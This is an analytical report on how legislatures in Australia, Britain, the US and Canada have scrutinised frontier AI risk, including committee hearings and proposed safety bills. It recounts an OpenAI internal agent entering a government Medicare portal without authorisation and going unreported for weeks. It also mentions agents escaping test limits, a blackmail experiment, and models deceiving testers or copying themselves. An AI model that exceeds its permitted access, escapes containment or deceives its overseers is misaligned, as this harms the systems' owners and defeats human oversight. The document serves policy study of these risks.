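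OpenAI had also made changes. Staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet improperly. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to check about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. It had also raised the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, to a "low double-digit percentage". The new monitoring matters most, because it could shorten delays like the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. The committee had to take all of this on trust, because an outsider cannot see how OpenAI divides its computing power or what it counts as alignment.

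Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, a former American ambassador to Australia who is now its international special envoy. Bleich accepted that some risks from AI "are no longer theoretical". Anthropic's agents had also hacked other organisations, but Orr said the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. That is some reassurance, but how much depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked, since OpenAI could probably have given the same answer honestly in early July.

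Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. They had good reasons to, since reporting costs less than complying with most regulation, would expose competitors' failures as well as their own, and would not stop either company from training any model.

### Slower AI, trained in Australia

Anthropic went further than reporting in its written submission, telling the committee that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the work needed to keep models under control, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). It said the industry therefore needed to slow down, which Amodei calls "pacing the frontier". Anthropic asked governments, including Australia's, to place safety obligations on AI companies. It also asked Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence and national security, and to let companies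 train them there.

These requests can be consistent. Someone can think the whole industry should go slower and still prefer the training to happen in a friendly democracy. A data centre in Australia would speed up AI only if it added to the world's computing power instead of replacing a site elsewhere. But Australia could help slow frontier AI development without hosting any training, and hosting it would suit Anthropic commercially even if nobody slowed down.

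Anthropic's argument from defence is weaker. The company said Australia needed advanced models to defend itself because hostile governments and other attackers were already using them. But a country can use a model without having trained it. Australian agencies could run an American model on secure computers in Canberra, much as they fly American aircraft.

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and songs to train a model, and Anthropic said that Australian copyright law prevented it from doing this in the country. It wanted targeted exemptions, similar to an opt-out system that the government had been considering, under which companies could use a work unless its owner objected. AI companies say they could not feasibly make separate agreements with so many owners. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, called this a fallacy, pointing out that it manages many rights and contracts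 on a far smaller budget.

Google and Microsoft were more worried about regulation, arguing that too much of it would make Australia unattractive to investors and deprive the country of a boost to productivity. Google said that existing laws already covered AI and that any further rules should be made sector by sector. It said separate Australian rules could isolate the country from international standards, raise exporters' costs and delay the arrival of new technology. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry accepted the need for standards but wanted them broadly in line with other countries'.

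Google's objection is reasonable for rules about products. If Australia required its own design for chatbots, a company might well launch there last. The objection is much weaker for incident reporting, because California and the European Union already require developers to report some serious incidents, and a company could send the Australian government much the same information.

The breach also casts doubt on the claim that existing laws cover AI. Hacking offences generally require that a person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended unauthorised access, and in October the government was still working out whether the breach had broken the law. A sector-by-sector approach is also hard to apply. The agent was doing research for an American company and the victim was a government website, so it is hard to say which sector the breach belongs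 to.

### The letter to the prime minister

The committee sent Albanese its early advice on the night of 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee's main proposals on frontier AI were to place independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents, and to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The committee also wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly examine new regulation. It asked the government to review copyright law so that creators keep control of their work and get paid for it.

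Independent senator David Pocock, a committee member, said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before it went out. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that a marked-up copy contained several suggestions from a senior adviser, who had written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of scrutinising the government.

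The chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, and the deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted that the committee was independent. Briskey praised its collaborative approach and said it was about "getting above politics". She acknowledged that members disagreed about the overall approach but said they had reached consensus on the letter. In the replies that The Queenslander published, neither denied that the adviser had seen a draft.

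The marked-up copy shows that the adviser had a chance to influence the letter, but only a comparison of the drafts would show whether the committee changed anything as a result. Duniam's support is the best evidence against Pocock's suspicion, since an opposition senator has no obvious reason to accept edits that merely protect a Labor prime minister. But it is not evidence against Pocock's other worry, about the two major parties agreeing with each other.

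The Greens complained more broadly that the committee was a "stitch up", and a GetUp petition addressed to Kate Chaney objected that Labor and the Coalition dominated it. On the 2024 Senate committee, Labor could not adopt a report alone, so the Greens and Pocock had some bargaining power. In 2026, a crossbencher could only dissent once the major parties had agreed.

Other critics thought the committee had been too gentle with the companies. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote on 7 October that it was disappointing that members had not asked Kwon "a few harder questions". According to Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied those questions himself when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October. *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece in The Point from the Australia Institute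 think tank, asked in its title whether the exercise was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch".

Duniam's reply was weak, because preparing questions is a committee's job and Walsh could not have known beforehand what the members would leave out. The charge of softness is only partly fair, though. Kwon's admission that the breach might have stayed secret was useful, and Briskey told him it was "utterly unacceptable". But OpenAI had apologised publicly the week before, so Kwon had come prepared to apologise. Members could have pressed Kwon harder by asking about decisions, such as who chose to wait after 12 August, or what legal deadline for reporting the company would accept. The emails detailing the sequence of events came out only on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, a former member of the 2024 committee. By then the joint committee had finished its hearings.

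### The regulator and the final report

Albanese announced the planned AI safety regulator on 10 November, before the committee had finished and 48 days after he had revealed the breach. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* presented the regulator as a response to the breach. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that a rapid review of the incident had produced 18 recommendations, including a duty on companies to report misaligned behaviour by AI and possible changes to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

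A duty to report misaligned behaviour could be much broader than the one Kwon and Orr had welcomed. Misalignment covers any action that a system's users did not intend, from hacking a server to skipping a tedious part of a task without telling them. If companies reported all of it, the regulator would be overwhelmed with trivial reports. But if the duty covered only successful hacks, the regulator would never hear about a model that tried to deceive its testers and failed, which could be the more important warning. The law will need a threshold based on how dangerous the behaviour is, and that will be difficult to write.

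The change to the criminal law would deal with the problem of intent. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company's managers wanted a bribe paid, and the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent one. If a similar offence applied to AI, liability would depend on whether the developer had taken proper precautions, not on what the agent or its developer intended. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it let an agent without the usual safeguards operate on the open internet.

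The committee published its report about a week before its deadline, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes proposals to help small businesses use AI, make developers pay for the work they train on, and encourage employers to consult their staff before introducing AI. On frontier risk, the committee supported a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor the technology and an AI Safety Regulator, which it noted Albanese had already announced.

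The Medicare breach offers a simple test of the main proposals. Most would have helped with only part of it:

| Proposal | Made by | Likely effect on the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Rapid review | A warning up to four weeks earlier |
| Independent experts inside companies | Committee's letter | The same, plus a check on OpenAI's account |
| Early access for security agencies | Committee's letter | Probably none |
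| Review of protections on government data | Committee's letter | Could have prevented it, if done in time |
| AI Safety Regulator | Albanese, final report | Depends on its powers |
| Dedicated parliamentary committee | Letter, final report | None, but more time to question the company |

A reporting duty can start only when a company knows it has something to report. A 72-hour limit, which the European Union applies to breaches of personal data, would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia by about 15 August, but would not have shortened the 54 days before that. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run, as OpenAI says it now does voluntarily.

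Independent experts would have been useful mainly after the breach. A few people could not read billions of runs, but they could have told the government, without waiting for the company's permission, what OpenAI's security team knew in August. They could also check claims like Kwon's about computing power. Keeping them independent would be difficult because they would rely on the company for access, desks and explanations. Bank supervisors who work inside banks face the same problem.

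Early access would have done little because security agencies would normally expect to test a model that a company was preparing to release, and the Medicare agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards. Testers who saw only the finished product could have correctly concluded that it was safe while the version that broke into the portal kept running inside the company. The condition would also have applied only to models trained in Australia.

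### Whether hosting gives Australia leverage

In making early access a condition of training, the committee relied on the idea that hosting data centres gives a country leverage over AI companies. On this argument, frontier developers need land, electricity and political stability for their data centres, and Australia has all three. At least one developer, Anthropic, has said that it wants to train there. The government can therefore demand safety measures in return, which it could not do if it only bought finished models from abroad. Duniam warned that Australia had limited time if it wanted to decide its AI future on its own terms instead of accepting those of big technology companies or foreign powers.

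How much leverage this gives depends on the companies' alternatives. Suppose a developer would save $100 million by training a model in Australia rather than in the next-best country. It would accept safety conditions that cost it less than that, and go elsewhere if they cost more. A copyright exemption would mostly remove a disadvantage and add little to Australia's appeal, because Japan and Singapore already have broad exceptions for training AI.

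Early access costs a developer very little, so Australia could easily impose it as a condition but may not need leverage to get it. Companies already let the British institute test their models without such a bargain. The measures that would matter most in an emergency, such as delaying a release or halting a training run, could cost billions, and a developer expecting them would probably build somewhere else. Leverage is therefore most useful for measures of moderate cost, such as resident inspectors or continuous monitoring of agents.

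A company can threaten to leave before it builds a data centre, but once it has spent billions on one, it cannot take the building with it. The government could then impose stricter rules, and fines would be easier to collect because the company would have assets in the country. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, and first studied it in mines and oil wells. But by then the government would also depend on the company. It would have jobs, tax revenue and power contracts to protect, and perhaps defence systems that rely on the company's models, as Anthropic recommends. Ministers might find it politically impossible to shut the site, even if they had the legal power to do so.

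Where a model is trained also has little to do with where it causes harm. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet, and the location of the computers running it made no difference to Services Australia. An Australian condition would not cover a model that a rival trained in another country, and a company can copy a model trained in Australia to servers overseas.

Hosting data centres does let a government send in inspectors and, if necessary, cut off the electricity, which is hard to do in any other way. If countries ever agreed to limit the training of the most powerful models, as Goldsmith suggested in the Lords, Australia could enforce the agreement on its own soil. This is a good reason to write inspection rights into any permit for a large data centre, but not to attract data centres that would otherwise be built in another country with equally strict rules.

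Pocock rejected the argument in a 69-page dissenting report. He accused the major parties of neglecting the risks of AI in favour of vague benefits and "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'", according to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper that consists mainly of the senator's own words. He thought they were too eager to help American companies build data centres and train frontier models, and that the committee had said too little or nothing about several matters of public concern.

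Pocock wanted stronger safeguards in law and no change to copyright without full consultation and the consent of most rights holders. He warned against Australia becoming the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands. He also proposed a 5 per cent levy on data centres' revenue and a pause on approving any data centre until strict rules were in place, including a ban on gas as the main power source and a requirement for additional renewable energy.

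Pocock is right that a promise of leverage means little until the government says what it will ask for and what it will do if a company refuses. The committee named one condition, early access, but companies could easily meet it. Although Pocock rejects the leverage argument, his pause would be the best way to test it. The government would withhold approvals until companies accepted its rules, and their decisions to stay or leave would show whether the major parties were right about Australia's appeal. But his detailed conditions for data centres deal with energy, water, planning and revenue, so meeting all of them would not make the models trained there any safer.

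### Legislation in 2027

The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age. None of the committee's recommendations is law, and the government has not yet said which it accepts. The proposed regulator's powers will be the most important part of the bill. If the regulator can only receive reports and issue fines, Australia will still have nobody who can stop the release of a dangerous model.

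The breach is a better candidate for one of Kingdon's policy windows than any earlier event in Canberra. It can be tied to a specific date, 23 September. Proposals were ready, since officials had drafted mandatory guardrails in 2024 and the Senate committee had recommended an AI act. Albanese had a reason to act because he had complained about OpenAI at the United Nations. It probably helped that the government itself was the victim. In 2025 officials had mapped only harms that had already occurred, and the breach was now a harm of that kind.

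The joint committee's influence is harder to see. It existed before the breach became public, and it gave the companies a place to make their admissions. Its letter came four weeks before Albanese's announcement. But if his office was commenting on the committee's drafts in October, their agreement in November might mean either that the committee had persuaded the government or that the government had told the committee what it would accept.

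Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so it will need the Coalition or the Greens to pass the legislation. The joint report makes a deal with the Coalition look more likely than it did in 2024, when Coalition senators would accept an AI act only as a last resort.

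## Testimony to committees in Britain, the United States and Canada

OpenAI would probably not have made its admissions in Sydney if a committee had not questioned it. In a hearing, legislators choose and question outside witnesses, who do not speak in parliamentary debates, and a transcript records the answers for anyone to check later. A committee can also hear a company's critics and its representatives on the same day, as British MPs did in October 2026.

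Lying to Congress is a crime in the United States, and a congressional committee can subpoena people and documents. British and Canadian committees can also send for both, but they rarely punish anyone who refuses. The British House of Commons last fined someone in 1666. British law protects witnesses from being sued in Britain over their evidence. This matters to former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, though an American court might not recognise this protection.

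### Altman's proposal for licences

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the transcript. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an earlier remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Altman discussed in his reply.

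Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman still had not told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus, a critic, had drawn a more candid answer from him than the chair had. Altman still did not mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. Montgomery preferred to regulate uses of AI.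 Australian senators would face the same disagreement a year later.

Altman's plan would have applied to OpenAI before almost any other company. But it would also have made it harder for new companies to compete, so it is weak evidence that he was putting safety ahead of business.

### What three experts told senators in July

The same subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei on 25 July, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most specific warning. He said his company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Existing models could supply some of the knowledge hard to find in textbooks or online, but only incompletely and unreliably. He expected that models might fill in all the gaps in two or three years. He asked for tests and audits of new models before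 release, better security for the chip supply chain and the models themselves, and funding for research into how to test AI.

Legislators can check this forecast, unlike Ord's. In May 2025, just under two years later, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because the company could no longer rule out that it would substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This did not show that the model could fill every gap, but Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing.

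Bengio said AI might match human abilities within a few years or a couple of decades, and that five years would be too little time to prepare. He wanted national and international rules, far more research on safety, and non-profit laboratories in several countries to work on defences against rogue AI.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, a ban on algorithms that decide to kill people, and a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Companies would have to withdraw systems that broke the rules. An automatic kill switch might have stopped the Medicare breach, although in 2023 the kill switch sounded like the most far-fetched of his proposals.

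Most of the proposals had some effect, but few became American law:

| Proposal | Witness | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Altman | No federal law |
| Tests before release | Altman, Amodei | President Biden made large developers report test results in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Secure supply of chips | Amodei | The government tightened export rules in 2023 and later relaxed some of them |
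| Research into testing | Amodei | The government founded an AI safety institute, since renamed |
| Non-profit labs for defence | Bengio | No government network; Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 |
| Right to know it is a machine | Russell | Part of the European Union's AI Act |
| Kill switch | Russell | California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, and the governor vetoed it |

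Altman later dropped the idea of licences. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to adopt heavy-handed, European-style "prior approval" for AI, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and the European Union does not approve general-purpose models before release. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not defend the version he had proposed two years earlier. His testimony can't show whether he had learned something in the meantime or whether licences had become less useful to OpenAI.

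### Witnesses who called it science fiction

In September 2023 the subcommittee heard from Bill Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Dally said uncontrollable general AI was science fiction, because AI was a computer program limited by its training and inputs, and people would always decide how much power to give it.

Dally was right that people choose what to connect an AI system to. But the Medicare agent was also a computer program, and although OpenAI had given it access to the internet, nobody had decided to give it access to the server. His argument is stronger against fears of a machine with mysterious powers than against concerns about a capable agent with a careless owner. Nvidia also had an interest in persuading senators that its customers' products were controllable.

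Some people with no commercial interest in AI also doubted the danger. In February 2024 the House of Lords communications committee reported that "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" were exaggerated, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee thought ministers should worry more about near-term risks such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. Its concern about cyberattacks has proved justified, but AI agents have since begun to hack systems without instructions, so near-term security is now harder to separate from loss of control.

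*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the Commons Library's briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement among experts about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A committee can handle this by hearing both sides at once. In December 2025 Parliament's human rights committee questioned Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, together with Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

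### Former employees, China and a Canadian bill

American senators questioned former AI laboratory staff two years before British MPs did. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) covers a September 2024 hearing with William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. Saunders thought general AI could arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

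Saunders's claim about theft is much better evidence than his forecast about general AI. He had worked at OpenAI and knew what its engineers could access, whereas his forecast was one informed guess among many. OpenAI could also have rebutted the theft claim with its own records.

In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing about why the United States had to lead in AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members to expect transformative systems by the end of 2026, which has turned out to be a good forecast. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, that lost control of its AI might create an independent actor that every other country would have to deal with. Her colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require general AI to follow human values and the law.

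Tokuda's question points to a problem with the hearing's premise, since hurrying to beat China makes things worse if the winner can't control what it builds. British peers debated the same issue seven months later.

Bengio appeared before the Canadian House of Commons industry committee in February 2024, while it was studying Bill C-27, which included a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He told MPs that superhuman AI might arrive within two decades or even a few years, and that they should pass a law immediately even if it was imperfect. He also wanted companies to register their most powerful systems with the government.

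The committee had not finished with the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill's passage. Bengio's advice to accept an imperfect law looks better in hindsight, since Canada got no law. But MPs had reasons to be slow, because the bill left much of its detail to later regulations and combined AI with a long and contested reform of privacy law.

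### The Commons hearing of 13 October 2026

British MPs came to discuss catastrophic risk through an inquiry into AI and work. In April 2026, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee opened one of the inquiry's hearings by asking about the race to build frontier AI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). In July the committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute, and in a letter of 7 September it complained that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

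By then another committee's chair was asking the AI minister about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The business committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited four companies to a hearing and published its likely questions three weeks ahead. According to the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), MPs wanted to know whether safety testing before release should be compulsory, what would stop a race to the bottom, and whether firms would accept a duty to report incidents such as deception, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing.

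MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from the critics first, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Four researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Geoffrey Irving and Aengus Lynch, appeared at 2pm. Lynch was the lead author of the blackmail experiment that peers and Charlton had cited. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed at 3pm, and the director of the AI Security Institute appeared with two senior officials at 4pm.

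All the researchers were technical people, while three of the four companies sent witnesses with "policy" in their job titles. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff at the time of the Bletchley summit. Such witnesses know which legal requirements a company is willing to accept, but they are less likely to know why a particular safeguard failed.

Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told MPs that companies were building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them. He said that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Anthropic had already conceded much of this in Sydney, when it called for the whole industry to slow down. It nevertheless kept building models, which is roughly the practice Kokotajlo criticised.

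Kokotajlo also said he had come to believe that OpenAI would not behave responsibly. OpenAI's fullest answer to that charge was the evidence Jason Kwon had given in Sydney a week earlier. The new monitoring Kwon described deals with one kind of failure, but it does not show how much risk OpenAI would accept to stay ahead of its rivals.

The former staff also described pressure to keep quiet. Kokotajlo said he had felt he should "mince" his words "a bit" in public, and that some internal research and forecasts were never published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024.

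Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said afterwards that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In Sydney, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already disagreed about regulation, so their disagreement here was predictable. Byrne was also launching an inquiry, which gave him a reason to make its first day sound dramatic.

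He also reported that officials, when questioned, admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act. This fits a letter of 23 September in which Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

About a week before the Commons hearing, former laboratory staff warned a city council hearing in New York that humanity might lose control of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. At the same hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Their answer was honest, since nobody can estimate that risk reliably, but without an estimate the companies can't show that it is low enough to accept.

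### The committee's ten gaps

The inquiry has no end date. The committee plans to publish short reports, call for evidence on one question at a time and return to questions that witnesses have not answered. This approach suits a subject that changes every few months. The first report came out on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) opens with an economic argument. AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust it, and agents that escape from tests and enter government systems have damaged that trust. This is much the same argument that Charlton made in Sydney, and it has the same weakness when applied to catastrophes, but the report's recommendations go much further than his.

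The committee found ten gaps in British law and policy. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model, check a company's safety claims independently or stop a release. Companies do not have to report incidents or give evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The remaining gaps concern models under development, irreversible releases, compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers.

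The gap on models under development is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, because a law that applied only from a model's release would not have covered the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal. The committee wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, as well as enforceable containment. It also wants stronger safeguards for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer can't recall them.

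Any British power to stop a model would have the same limited reach as an Australian one, as the committee acknowledged. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will help secure in 2027.

Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. They would normally have to reply by the middle of January 2027. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called in September for a new regulator to cover the whole AI supply chain. That committee's chair, Alex Sobel, introduced the bill to ban superintelligent AI, but the main risks listed in the table of contents of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), are to equality, privacy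 and legal remedies. The committee works by agreement among members of several parties, who may find it easier to agree about the risk of discrimination than the risk of extinction.

### What legislators asked about

American legislators asked about extinction most bluntly, as Kennedy did, but often moved on to more familiar topics. The July 2023 hearing is a good example. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on a forum popular with people worried about AI, describes a "surprising amount" of discussion of existential risk. But the press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, puts election security first, and the one from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), leads with Big Tech's role in smaller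 AI firms, supply chains and jobs moving overseas. Both senators later wrote a bill on superintelligence, so the press releases probably reflect what they expected voters to care about.

In US hearings, discussion of national security was usually about China, while British MPs were more concerned with terrorists, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign models. Canadian MPs spent much of their time on the wording of their bill, including which systems would count as "high-impact".

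The most personal testimony was about children. In September 2025 Hawley chaired a US Senate hearing at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children, some of whom later died by suicide. In Canada, children came up mainly in discussions of privacy, because Bill C-27 would have treated their data as sensitive. Committees have a reason to address harm to children first, even if they think extinction matters more, because parents can describe harm that has already happened and no witness can do that for extinction.

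### Witnesses' interests and a missing report

Nearly everyone who testifies about frontier AI has something to gain. Companies want rules they find acceptable. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which would presumably have more work if standards became compulsory, and Kokotajlo runs a group that publishes forecasts about AI. But when Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, he believed he was giving up shares worth about $1.7 million, though the company later let him keep them. His refusal does not show that his views are correct, but it makes it hard to argue that he was motivated by money.

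Committees learn most when witnesses describe something they saw or admit something that hurts their own side. Examples are Kwon's admission that the Medicare breach might have stayed secret and the officials' admission that the government had no decision to announce. Second-hand evidence is worth much less. Koopman reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5 per cent, but MPs could not ask that employee what the estimate was based on.

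A report can make such opinions look firmer than they are. The committee wrote that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks" and supported this with four passages of oral evidence. The passages have low question numbers, which suggests they come from the start of the hearing, when only the critics had spoken. The claim is probably true, and Anthropic agrees with it, but documents or test results would have supported it better.

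Byrne has since tried to get a document. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, had studied internal data at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to Byrne, summarised the findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. At double the speed, the progress made during the Australian government's 16-month delay would take eight months.

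Anthropic had removed parts of the published report, and on 4 December White refused to give MPs the full version because it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason has merit, since a leak could speed up a race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the public then has to trust the company about AI improving AI, which many witnesses consider the most likely path to losing control.

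Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Confidentiality would address most of Anthropic's objection if MPs kept the report secret. If the company refuses again, the committee could order it to produce the report. Similarly, in 2018 a Commons committee made an American businessman visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents. An order would be much harder to enforce if nobody in Britain has a copy.

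## Bills to test, restrict or ban advanced AI

The METR study that Anthropic would not show British MPs in full also drew a reaction in Washington. In November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already introduced a much broader ban with Bernie Sanders. Theirs is one of five recent proposals, four American and one British, that deal directly with the most powerful models:

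| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Take part in government testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish safety plans, report incidents, accept outside checks | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |
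| Sobel bill (Britain) | AI that could badly damage national security by defeating human authorities | Do not develop it | Criminal courts | Fines or prison | Introduced September 2026, without government support |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, or any one of six "precursor" traits | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy it | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced September 2026 |
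| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models, but blocking one requires an imminent risk | Accept periodic outside evaluation | Commerce Department, through a federal court | Court order blocking the model | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

None of these is law. The three bills in Congress will expire if they don't pass before the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

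### A test that nobody has to pass

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That many operations would take about a month on 100,000 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

The US Congress text would require the developer of such a model to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and the trained model itself on request. The department's testers would attack each model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to. They would then estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use by an enemy, and the model deceiving its operators. The term also covers a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no laboratory test could measure. In a press release archived by Capitol Releases,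 Blumenthal said the testers would look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

The developer would have to take part in testing, but could then release the model without breaking this law, even if the report was damning. The bill is mainly a way of gathering evidence for a later one. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licences. The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise.

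Julian Hill asked for something similar in Canberra in 2023, when he wanted AI studied before rules were made. That approach made more sense then, because models were improving more slowly.

The bill also bans only the release of untested AI, and it defines release as giving outsiders access. A developer that cooperated with the programme could keep running an internal agent, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, regardless of the test results.

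### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the main AI safety bill before Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party.

The trigger is again 10²⁶ operations, and the duties then grow with the size of the company. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

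- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

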